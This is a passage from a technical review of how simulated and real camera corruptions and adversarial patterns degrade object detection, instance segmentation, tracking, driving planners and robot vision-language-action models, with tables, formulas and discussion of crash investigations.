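| | mAP75 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Faster R-CNN | mAP50 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | mAP75 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

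Tuning on strips recovered 42 percent of the mAP50 that DETR had lost, 27 percent of YOLOX's loss and 19 percent of Faster R-CNN's. Compared with the clean-tuned control, DETR gained 0.15 and YOLOX 0.09, but Faster R-CNN gained only 0.02. Most of Faster R-CNN's improvement came from the additional training rather than the strips.

DETR and YOLOX did better on the same damaged images once their weights had changed, although their architectures and the boxes they had to predict stayed the same. This shows that some of their loss came from unfamiliar colours. The strips had left some of the information that the detectors needed, and part of the loss was avoidable even though the models had to predict boxes.

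The results at the two thresholds also suggest that the strips did not mainly remove the detail needed to place edges. If they had, training should have restored a smaller share of the lost accuracy at the strict threshold than at the loose one. It restored about the same share or more, recovering 47 percent of the lost mAP75 for DETR, 60 percent for YOLOX and 19 percent for Faster R-CNN.

The remaining loss may not be permanent. Seven hundred images are few for training a detector, and Faster R-CNN responded better to a different corruption when Müller and colleagues added lens blur to its training. Zhang and colleagues tested the tuned detectors only on simulated strips, and they warn that the improvement may not carry over to images from a camera under real interference. They did not report how the tuned detectors performed on clean images, so we don't know whether tuning reduced accuracy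 on them.

### From proposal to mask

In Mask R-CNN, errors can pass from one step to the next:

1. The backbone computes features for the whole image, and the proposal stage picks rectangles that probably contain objects.
2. The network crops the features inside each proposal and resamples them to a small grid of fixed size.
3. From this crop, the head predicts a label, a confidence score and an adjusted box. Duplicate removal then deletes overlapping boxes.
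4. The network makes a second crop, this time from the adjusted box, and draws a mask on a grid of 28 by 28 cells. It draws one mask for every class and keeps the one for the predicted label.
5. The software stretches that mask to the size of the box and places it in the image.

An object without a proposal gets no mask, as happened to several road users in the street study. A wrong label makes even a perfect outline count as an error. A misplaced box limits the mask because Mask R-CNN can't mark pixels outside the box, but the size of the effect depends on the direction of the error. The table shows this for a square object 96 pixels wide, assuming the mask branch correctly marks every object pixel inside the box.

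| Error in the box | Box IoU | Best possible mask IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted sideways by 24 pixels | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 12 pixels too large on every side | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 pixels too small on every side | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A loose box doesn't always spoil a mask, because the mask can leave the empty part of the box blank. But if the box cuts off part of the object, the mask loses that part too, because nothing later in the network can restore it.

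A pose estimator that runs after a detector depends on it in the same way. In one example from *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images*, a simulated elastic warp made the detector in a two-stage system report a camera more than once and miss a laptop, so the laptop's pose could not be estimated. The paper concludes that detection is the bottleneck of such systems on degraded images.

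### Box scores against mask scores

Mask R-CNN's masks have the same missed objects, labels and confidence scores as its boxes. Comparing box AP with mask AP from the same model therefore isolates the error added by outlining the objects. Michaelis and colleagues measured both under their 15 simulated corruptions.

| Model and dataset | Box AP, clean to corrupted | Retention | Mask AP, clean to corrupted | Retention |
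|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, COCO | 37.3 to 18.7 | 50.1% | 34.2 to 16.8 | 49.1% |
| Mask R-CNN with deformable convolutions, COCO | 41.1 to 23.3 | 56.7% | 37.2 to 20.7 | 55.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, COCO | 41.2 to 20.7 | 50.2% | 35.7 to 17.6 | 49.3% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, COCO | 50.6 to 32.7 | 64.7% | 43.8 to 28.1 | 64.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 37.5 to 11.7 | 31.1% | 32.7 to 10.0 | 30.5% |

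Masks did worse than boxes every time, as expected from the geometry of thin and ragged objects. The difference was never more than one percentage point, except under Zhang and colleagues' colour strips, where it was two. Most of the loss has already happened by the time the network draws a mask, so outlining the object adds very little to it.

Altındiş and colleagues give figures for each corruption, which show where the small difference between boxes and masks arises. Their box and mask scores for Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50 come from separate experiments, but apparently from the same model. Masks retained less of their accuracy than boxes under 14 of the 15 corruptions and tied under the other, a change in colour saturation. The difference was largest under motion blur (38.9 percent for boxes, 36.4 for masks) and defocus (43.8 and 41.8), which smear the edges that a mask has to follow. It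 was less than half a point in fog, which fades those edges without moving them.

The coarse grid may be one reason blur does not harm masks more. On an object 280 pixels wide, each cell of the mask covers 10 pixels, so a blur a few pixels wide removes detail too fine for the mask to contain. PointRend's retention showed that its finer outlines were neither a clear weakness nor a protection.

Learning to predict masks made the boxes slightly more robust. Altındiş and colleagues trained the detector with and without a mask branch. The mask branch raised box AP from 40.2 to 40.9 on clean images and from 22.4 to 23.4 on corrupted ones, with the largest gain, 1.9 points, under impulse noise. These are small differences between single models, but they go against the idea that every added output makes a network more fragile. They fit Mao and colleagues' argument that learning several tasks can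 strengthen one of them.

Training on repainted images also helped masks about as much as boxes. When Michaelis and colleagues added these images to the training set, mask retention rose from 49 to 58 percent on COCO and from 31 to 46 percent on Cityscapes. Training on repainted images alone did not produce the poor masks they had expected, given that repainting can change an object's contours.

### Outlining without cropping to a box

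Some segmentation models avoid the crop. SOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts each object's mask from the cell at the object's centre, without using a box. CondInst generates a small set of filters for each object and applies them to features from the whole image. Mask2Former uses learned queries, each of which predicts a label and a mask over the whole image.

Bad boxes are probably not the main cause of damaged masks, because box-free designs hold up little or no better than comparable models that predict boxes. SOLO and SOLOv2 retained only two or three percentage points more than Mask R-CNN in Altındiş and colleagues' tests, and in Schiappa and colleagues' tests Mask2Former tied with MaskDINO, which also predicts boxes. YOLACT++ was much more robust than any of them, but it trims its finished masks to fit boxes, so independence from boxes does not explain its robustness.

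CondInst and Mask2Former also lost accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated strips. The test favours Mask2Former because the researchers made the annotations by correcting its predictions by hand, so any errors they left in would count as correct.

Models that don't use boxes can also lose accuracy on outlines. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that mark the pixels of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, without boxes or class labels. It scored them by Dice, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the sum of their areas. The models kept about 97 percent of their clean score in simulated fog. Gaussian noise lowered the score of one model, SINet-v2, from 0.734 to 0.566, a drop of 23 percent, and motion blur lowered it even more than noise did. Detectors show a similar pattern, losing little accuracy in fog and a lot under noise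 and blur.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) can use a box as a hint about which object to outline, but it encodes the whole image, so the mask can extend beyond the box. Meta trained SAM on imprecise boxes, adding random errors to each coordinate with a standard deviation of a tenth of the box's side, up to 20 pixels. Shifting a box sideways by a tenth of its width gives an IoU of 0.82 with the original box. SAM should therefore tolerate moderately imprecise boxes, but a box that lies between two cars may lead it to outline the wrong one.

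An experimenter could separate SAM's own errors from the detector's, in systems like those Schiappa and colleagues tested, by giving SAM the annotated boxes on corrupted images and then shifted boxes on clean images.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*, compared two other approaches to semantic segmentation under 15 simulated corruptions. Both use open-vocabulary models, which accept any class name as text. Region-based models propose masks and then label each one, while pixel-based models match each pixel's features to the class names. The pixel-based Cascade-CLIP had nearly the same clean accuracy as the region-based DeOP but retained about 7 percentage points more of it under corruption. Feng and colleagues say this is because noise can spoil an entire proposed region, whereas damage to one pixel's features stays local.

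That explanation doesn't fit the paper's other results. The next table gives retention averaged over four versions of two datasets, for the models the paper explicitly assigns to one approach or the other.

| Pixel-based | Retention | Region-based | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-Seg | 73% | SAN | 73% |
| Cascade-CLIP | 71% | EBSeg | 72% |
| SED | 65% | FC-CLIP | 71% |
| | | SCAN | 70% |
| | | MAFT-Plus | 69% |
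| | | DeOP | 64% |

Both groups average 70 percent. Cascade-CLIP and DeOP also differ in how they adapt CLIP, the image and text model both are built on. Cascade-CLIP adds learned prompts and leaves CLIP's own processing unchanged, while DeOP inserts extra modules. Feng and colleagues name those modules as a reason for DeOP's fragility, so the 7-point gap can't be attributed to the choice between pixels and regions.

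### What a good crop does for a label

A box also determines which part of the image the classifier receives. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) tested three ImageNet classifiers on 1,130 photographs from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in cluttered rooms, using 14 simulated distortions at three severities. He gave the classifiers either the full photograph or only the part inside a hand-drawn box around the object, enlarged to the same input size. All three were more accurate on the cropped objects at every severity, and cropping helped against every type of distortion.

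Borji describes this as greater robustness, but cropping also raised accuracy on clean images by about 20 to 30 percent. If cropping raised a classifier's accuracy from 30 to 50 percent on clean images and from 15 to 25 percent on corrupted ones, corruption would halve its accuracy with or without cropping. The experiment shows that cropping improves accuracy on corrupted images, but not that it reduces the share of accuracy lost to corruption.

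A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. Borji trained three copies of a small classifier on COCO objects, using full images, boxes, or objects cut out along their masks and placed on a dark background. On 300 clean test images, they scored 66.9, 78.0 and 80.3 percent. Under the 14 distortions, the copy trained on cut-out objects was the most accurate, and it did better still when the distortion covered only the object and left the background clean. The box and cut-out copies differed by only about seven images on the clean test, so clean accuracy explains less of the difference between them under distortion than it does of their lead over the full-image copy. Damage to the background evidently interferes with recognising the object.

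A loose proposal can therefore give a detector's output a wrong label as well as a loose box, because the crop contains more damaged background and perhaps less of the object. Borji's boxes and masks came from human annotators, but a detector has to find its own crop in the corrupted image. The benefit he measured is thus closer to an upper limit than to what Mask R-CNN would gain.

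## What detection errors do to tracking, driving and robots

A conventional driving system processes camera frames in five steps. A detector finds the objects, a tracker links boxes from successive frames into moving objects, a prediction step extends their paths into the future, a planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Each step can enlarge an error from a corrupted frame, pass it on or absorb it. mAP measures only the first step, so even the large losses Liao and colleagues found in vehicle detection don't show how a car would behave.

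### A short box makes a car seem farther away

Suppose a strip of false colour covers the wheels of a parked car, and the detector boxes only the part above the strip. One simple way to estimate how far away the car is uses the height of its box. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give the formula for a pinhole camera, the simplest model of how a camera forms an image:

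L / D = s / f, so D = fL / s.

Here L is the object's real height, D its distance, s its height in the image and f the focal length, with s and f in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 50 pixels tall in the image.

| Height of the box, in pixels | IoU with the true box | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 30.0 m |
| 45 | 0.90 | 33.3 m |
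| 40 | 0.80 | 37.5 m |
| 25 | 0.50 | 60.0 m |

If the box covers a fraction q of the object's true height and is otherwise correct, its IoU is q and the estimated distance is D/q, where D is the true distance. A detection that barely passes the 0.5 IoU threshold can therefore place a car at twice its real distance.

This can use up a planner's safety margin. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop. Suppose the planner starts braking when the parked car seems to be 20 metres away. If every box is 10 percent too short, braking starts at 18 metres. If every box is 25 percent too short, braking starts at 15 metres, which leaves no margin. A box that is 25 percent too short but otherwise accurate still has an IoU of 0.75, so it counts as correct even under mAP75.

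IoU is generally a poor guide to distance errors. If twelve lost rows move the car up by 12 pixels without changing its height, the IoU falls to 0.61, but the distance estimated from its height stays at 30 metres. A system could instead estimate distance from the point where the car meets the road. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, that point is 50 pixels below the horizon when the car is 30 metres away. After the shift, it is only 38 pixels below the horizon's usual position, so the estimate rises to 39.5 metres.

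### How a tracker absorbs a brief error

When the box shrinks from 50 to 45 pixels between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, the parked car appears to jump 3.3 metres, which amounts to a speed of 100 metres per second. A tracker reduces such jumps by combining each new measurement with earlier ones. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design, which uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy measurements:

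1. The filter predicts each tracked object's position in the new frame from its last position and velocity.
2. The tracker pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by IoU.
3. For each pair, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the predicted position to the measured one, and corrects the velocity in a similar way.

If the filter moves 30 percent of the way, a single measurement of 33.3 metres changes an estimate of 30 metres to 31.

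The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes a track after R frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 6 frames for H and 60 for R. With these settings, a car that the detector misses for ten frames keeps its track, and the filter's predictions fill the gap. False detections that last only one or two frames don't start a track.

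How much protection this gives depends on how many consecutive misses the settings allow. If a detector misses a tracked car in 80 percent of frames, independently each time, the chance that it misses the car in all of the next six frames is 26 percent. For the next 60 frames, it is about one in 650,000. Wang and colleagues list limits of only 6 frames for Baidu's driving software, Apollo, and 5 for another driving system, Autoware. Real misses are also less independent, because fog or a dirty lens can hide the same car frame after frame.

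The rule that filters out phantoms also delays the tracking of real objects. If the detector finds a new car in each frame with independent probability p, the average wait for six consecutive detections is

(1 − p⁶) / (p⁶(1 − p)) frames.

This is about 9 frames, or 0.3 seconds, when p is 90 percent, and 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, when p is 50 percent. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 56 metres in 4.2 seconds. Flickering detections may therefore do more harm when an object first comes into view than when the tracker is already following it.

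### Shifted boxes and false velocities

Unlike a missed detection, which adds no new information, a misplaced box gives the tracker wrong information. The tracker's filter may treat the shift as real movement and change its estimate of the object's velocity. The predicted position then moves away from the object, and later correct boxes may no longer overlap the prediction enough to match.

Jia and colleagues measured this effect with deliberate attacks on YOLOv3 in 20 driving clips. Shifting the object's box in three consecutive frames was enough to separate the object from its track in nearly every clip. Attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25 percent of the time unless they lasted long enough for the tracker to delete the track. After a successful shift, the false track could last two seconds with the recommended settings, while the real object went untracked for 0.2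 seconds.

The experiment shows that a few wrong boxes can disrupt tracking even after the altered frames end, but ordinary corruption is unlikely to be as effective. The direction and size of each shift in the attacks were chosen deliberately, whereas random errors often point in different directions and partly cancel. A constant offset, such as one from a displaced lens, would make the boxes jump once and then move normally. The experiment also used hand-picked clips, altered recorded video rather than real objects, and measured lost tracks rather than collisions.

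### Tracking on corrupted video

Long gaps in detection were the main problem for the trackers in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which ran ByteTrack and BoT-SORT on videos of drones with simulated fog. The trackers used boxes from three sizes of the YOLO11 detector, with separate versions trained on clean images, an even mix of clean and foggy images, or only foggy ones. Tracking scores generally stayed high while the detector still found the drone, but fell sharply once the detector began to miss it. The trackers could not recover a drone that the detector had lost. Detectors trained on clean images were the most vulnerable in thick fog, and most of the improvement came from better detectors rather than a better tracker.

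The study used two scores that respond differently to a gap. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / true objects,

with each quantity summed over all frames. IDF1 pairs each real object with a single track and rewards the tracker for keeping the same identity throughout. Suppose a car is visible for 100 frames and the detector misses it in frames 41 to 50.

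| What the tracker does after the gap | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| continues the old track | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| starts a new track | 0.89 | 0.53 |

MOTA hardly changes when the tracker starts again, even though the tracker has to estimate the car's velocity from scratch. According to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a newer score, HOTA, balances detecting objects against linking their boxes over time and averages the result over 19 overlap thresholds.

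*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) adds errors of known size to annotated boxes to separate the effects of missed objects from those of imprecise boxes. In its severe setting, a gap in detection has a 2 percent chance of starting in each frame. The box errors combine offsets that persist along a track with smaller jitter that changes from frame to frame. This kind of test can show which errors a tracker tolerates. It does not run a detector on corrupted images, so it cannot show which errors a given corruption causes.

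Newer trackers such as MOTR carry learned features for each object from one frame to the next instead of matching boxes that have already been detected. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests MOTR and four related trackers on crowded pedestrian videos with simulated blur and coloured stripes. It limits the blur and stripes to strengths that earlier studies had produced physically. Within those limits, an optimiser searches for the most harmful version, so the test measures performance close to the worst case.

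### Errors that never reach the brakes

Wang and colleagues tested whether missed detections change what a car does. They printed stop signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide such signs from detectors, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then applied the same miss rates to a simulated car with a Kalman filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller like that of the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

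Depending on the pattern and the detector, the attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 percent of frames overall, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. Most misses happened far from the sign, where they did little harm. With one pattern, YOLOv3 found the sign in only 38 percent of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in 90 percent at 15 to 20 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour could still stop from that closer distance.

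This is good evidence that the share of missed frames does not predict dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is safe. Each test had ten runs per speed, and 30 runs without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 10 percent. The simulation also dropped each detection at random, according to the miss rate for that distance. If real misses lasted for many consecutive frames, the tracker would have been more likely to lose the sign.

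Changes to the system or the object produced failures:

- With gentler braking, at 3.4 instead of 6.0 metres per second squared, one of the same patterns made the car run the sign in 20 to 50 percent of runs at 35 miles per hour, depending on the tracker's settings.
- With pedestrians in patterned T-shirts, the car hit the person in 47 percent of runs on average. With YOLOv5, the rate rose from zero at 25 miles per hour to 60 percent at 35.
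- With patterns designed for the distances at which the car had to decide to brake, it ran the sign in about 70 percent of runs on average. For YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, an increase in the overall attack success rate from 41 to 62 percent raised violations from zero to 100 percent.

For fog and blur, it may therefore be more useful to measure whether the detector finds an object while the car still has room to brake than to measure overall accuracy. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour and 82 metres from 70. Fog that hides everything beyond 50 metres would leave enough room to stop at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

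### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score that takes this context into account. They trained a neural network to predict a car's future positions from a map and the objects around it. They then ran this planner twice, once with the annotated objects and once with a detector's output, and measured how much the predicted positions differed:

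PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) ).

The sum runs over moments in the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose that at one moment the planner gives a 90 percent probability to driving on and 10 percent to stopping. If the detector misses a car in a nearby car park and the plan does not change, the divergence is zero. If the detector reports a car straight ahead that isn't there, and this reverses the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76.

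To compare PKL with a standard score, Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from annotated scenes. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and orientation, stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast. For one leading detector, the scene with the worst PKL contained a false detection in front of the car. This made a truck ahead seem to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted a stop.

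They also asked people which of two sets of errors looked more dangerous, using 75 scenes on which the two scores disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79 percent agreed with PKL. Some comments suggested that people had misunderstood the task, and agreement with human judgement does not show that PKL predicts crashes.

The PKL score also depends on the planner. The most likely position predicted by Philion and colleagues' planner was on average 1.27 metres from the car's real one. A follow-up, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), says that scores should be compared only when they come from the same planner. PKL could show which detection errors under blur or noise matter for driving, but Philion and colleagues did not test corrupted camera images. PKL also cannot be used to compare detection with image classification, because a label for the whole picture gives the planner no object positions.

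### An oncoming lane marked as drivable

Liao and colleagues looked for dangerous errors by inspecting the road areas that their models marked as drivable in images with simulated colour strips. In one case, a model marked an oncoming lane as drivable after correctly excluding it on the clean image, which could lead a planner to choose a path into oncoming traffic. In another, the area marked as drivable shrank considerably, which might make a car stop or swerve unnecessarily.

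The damage did not grow steadily with the number of strips. In the second case, a map of the image regions that most influenced the model showed much less weight on the road with only a few strips, but looked closer to normal with more. Liao and colleagues suggest that stronger interference may affect several parts of the network in ways that offset each other. A simpler possibility is that the strips fell in different places.

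These individual examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often. Liao and colleagues also did not connect the models to a planner. A car with a lane map, or one that had already tracked the oncoming traffic, might reject the false area.

### Robots that turn images into movements

Some robots use a single vision-language-action model instead of a separate detector, tracker and planner. The model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models in a simulator against six kinds of camera attack.

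The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under three of them at full strength, averaged over four sets of tasks. The cut frames have 30 percent of their rows removed and the gap filled at the bottom, much like the stitched frames in *GlitchHiker*.

| Model | Clean | Colour strips | Cut frames | Blur from ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 96 | 66 | 45 |
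| π0 | 94 | 93 | 76 | 61 |
| π0-fast | 86 | 84 | 76 | 68 |

Colour strips hardly affected three of the four models. Lu and colleagues think this is because the strips leave the main objects recognisable, whereas severe blur and cut frames remove information about what the objects are and where they are. Objects below the cut also shift position in the image, which could make a robot reach for the wrong place. The three more robust models use more than one camera view, and Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may also have memorised which movements suit each scene.

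Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier attacks, report that colour strips succeed against these models 0.8 to 84 percent of the time. Both ends of that range match failure rates in Lu and colleagues' results, but the models also fail some tasks on clean images. With the weakest strips, π0 failed 0.8 percent of the tasks in one set, compared with 3.2 percent on clean images, so the strips did no harm. With the strongest strips, OpenVLA failed 84 percent of the longer tasks, compared with 46 percent without strips.

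Real interference did more damage than simulated interference. Lu and colleagues trained the models to pick up and place a block with a real robot arm, then ran ten trials for each model and attack. With colour strips, successes fell from 8 to 0 for OpenVLA-OFT, from 10 to 0 for π0-fast and from 10 to 6 for π0. These results clearly differ from the simulated ones, although the paper describes the simulated and real results as closely aligned. The difference may be because the simulation only recolours evenly spaced bands, without the lost rows or noise of real interference, or because the models for the real arm had learned the task from just one hour of demonstrations. Across the attacks, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

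Unlike a static image classifier's mistakes, a robot's mistakes also change the images it receives next. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an error in the image causes a wrong movement, the movement changes the view, and the new view leads to further errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, found that robot models tolerated moderate damage to their camera images better than small errors in their movements. When they added noise equal to 2.5 percent of the allowed range to the movements of one model, π0, its success rate fell to 52.4 percent, and at 5 percent it failed completely. Their explanation is that one wrong movement can take the robot into a situation its training demonstrations did not cover, where further mistakes become more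 likely. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling a task's length could quadruple it.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the most severely cut frames, π0 still completed 95 percent of the spatial-arrangement tasks, almost as many as with clean images. On longer tasks, its success rate fell from 85 to 45 percent. But the longer tasks were harder even with clean images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

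Training on damaged images helped here too, raising OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks with medium blur from zero to 67 percent. Performance on clean images fell by about 3 percent on average. The training covered the same six kinds of damage as the test, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends to other kinds. OpenVLA still failed every long task with medium-strength cut frames.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

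Evidence from cars already on the road comes mainly from crash investigations. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving" after four crashes in poor visibility, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

By July 2026, the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one fatal crash and another with an injury. These figures come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American site Electrek. In the crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. The investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

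On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Answers were due by 12 August. Tesla had announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models and rely on cameras. The investigation also covers a 2024 change to the warning for degraded system performance, from red with a sound to yellow without one.

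Crash reports like these can't show whether a detection error was the cause. The detector may have missed the object, found it too late for the tracker, misjudged its distance or passed a correct result to a planner that reacted badly. Drivers must supervise the system, but they didn't prevent these crashes either, and glare or fog may have impaired their view too. Nine crashes are also not enough to calculate a failure rate, which requires the distance driven in similar conditions and the number of times the system coped.

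The opposite error, braking for something that is not there, is just as hard to trace from complaints. On the same day as the requests, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A phantom detection could cause such braking, but so could a wrong speed limit or overcautious planning.

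An investigator with the recorded sensor data and a working copy of the software could replay the seconds before a crash, substituting the correct objects for the detector's output, to see whether the car would have braked in time. This requires a system with a separate detector. A single network that maps images directly to steering and braking may have no boxes to correct.
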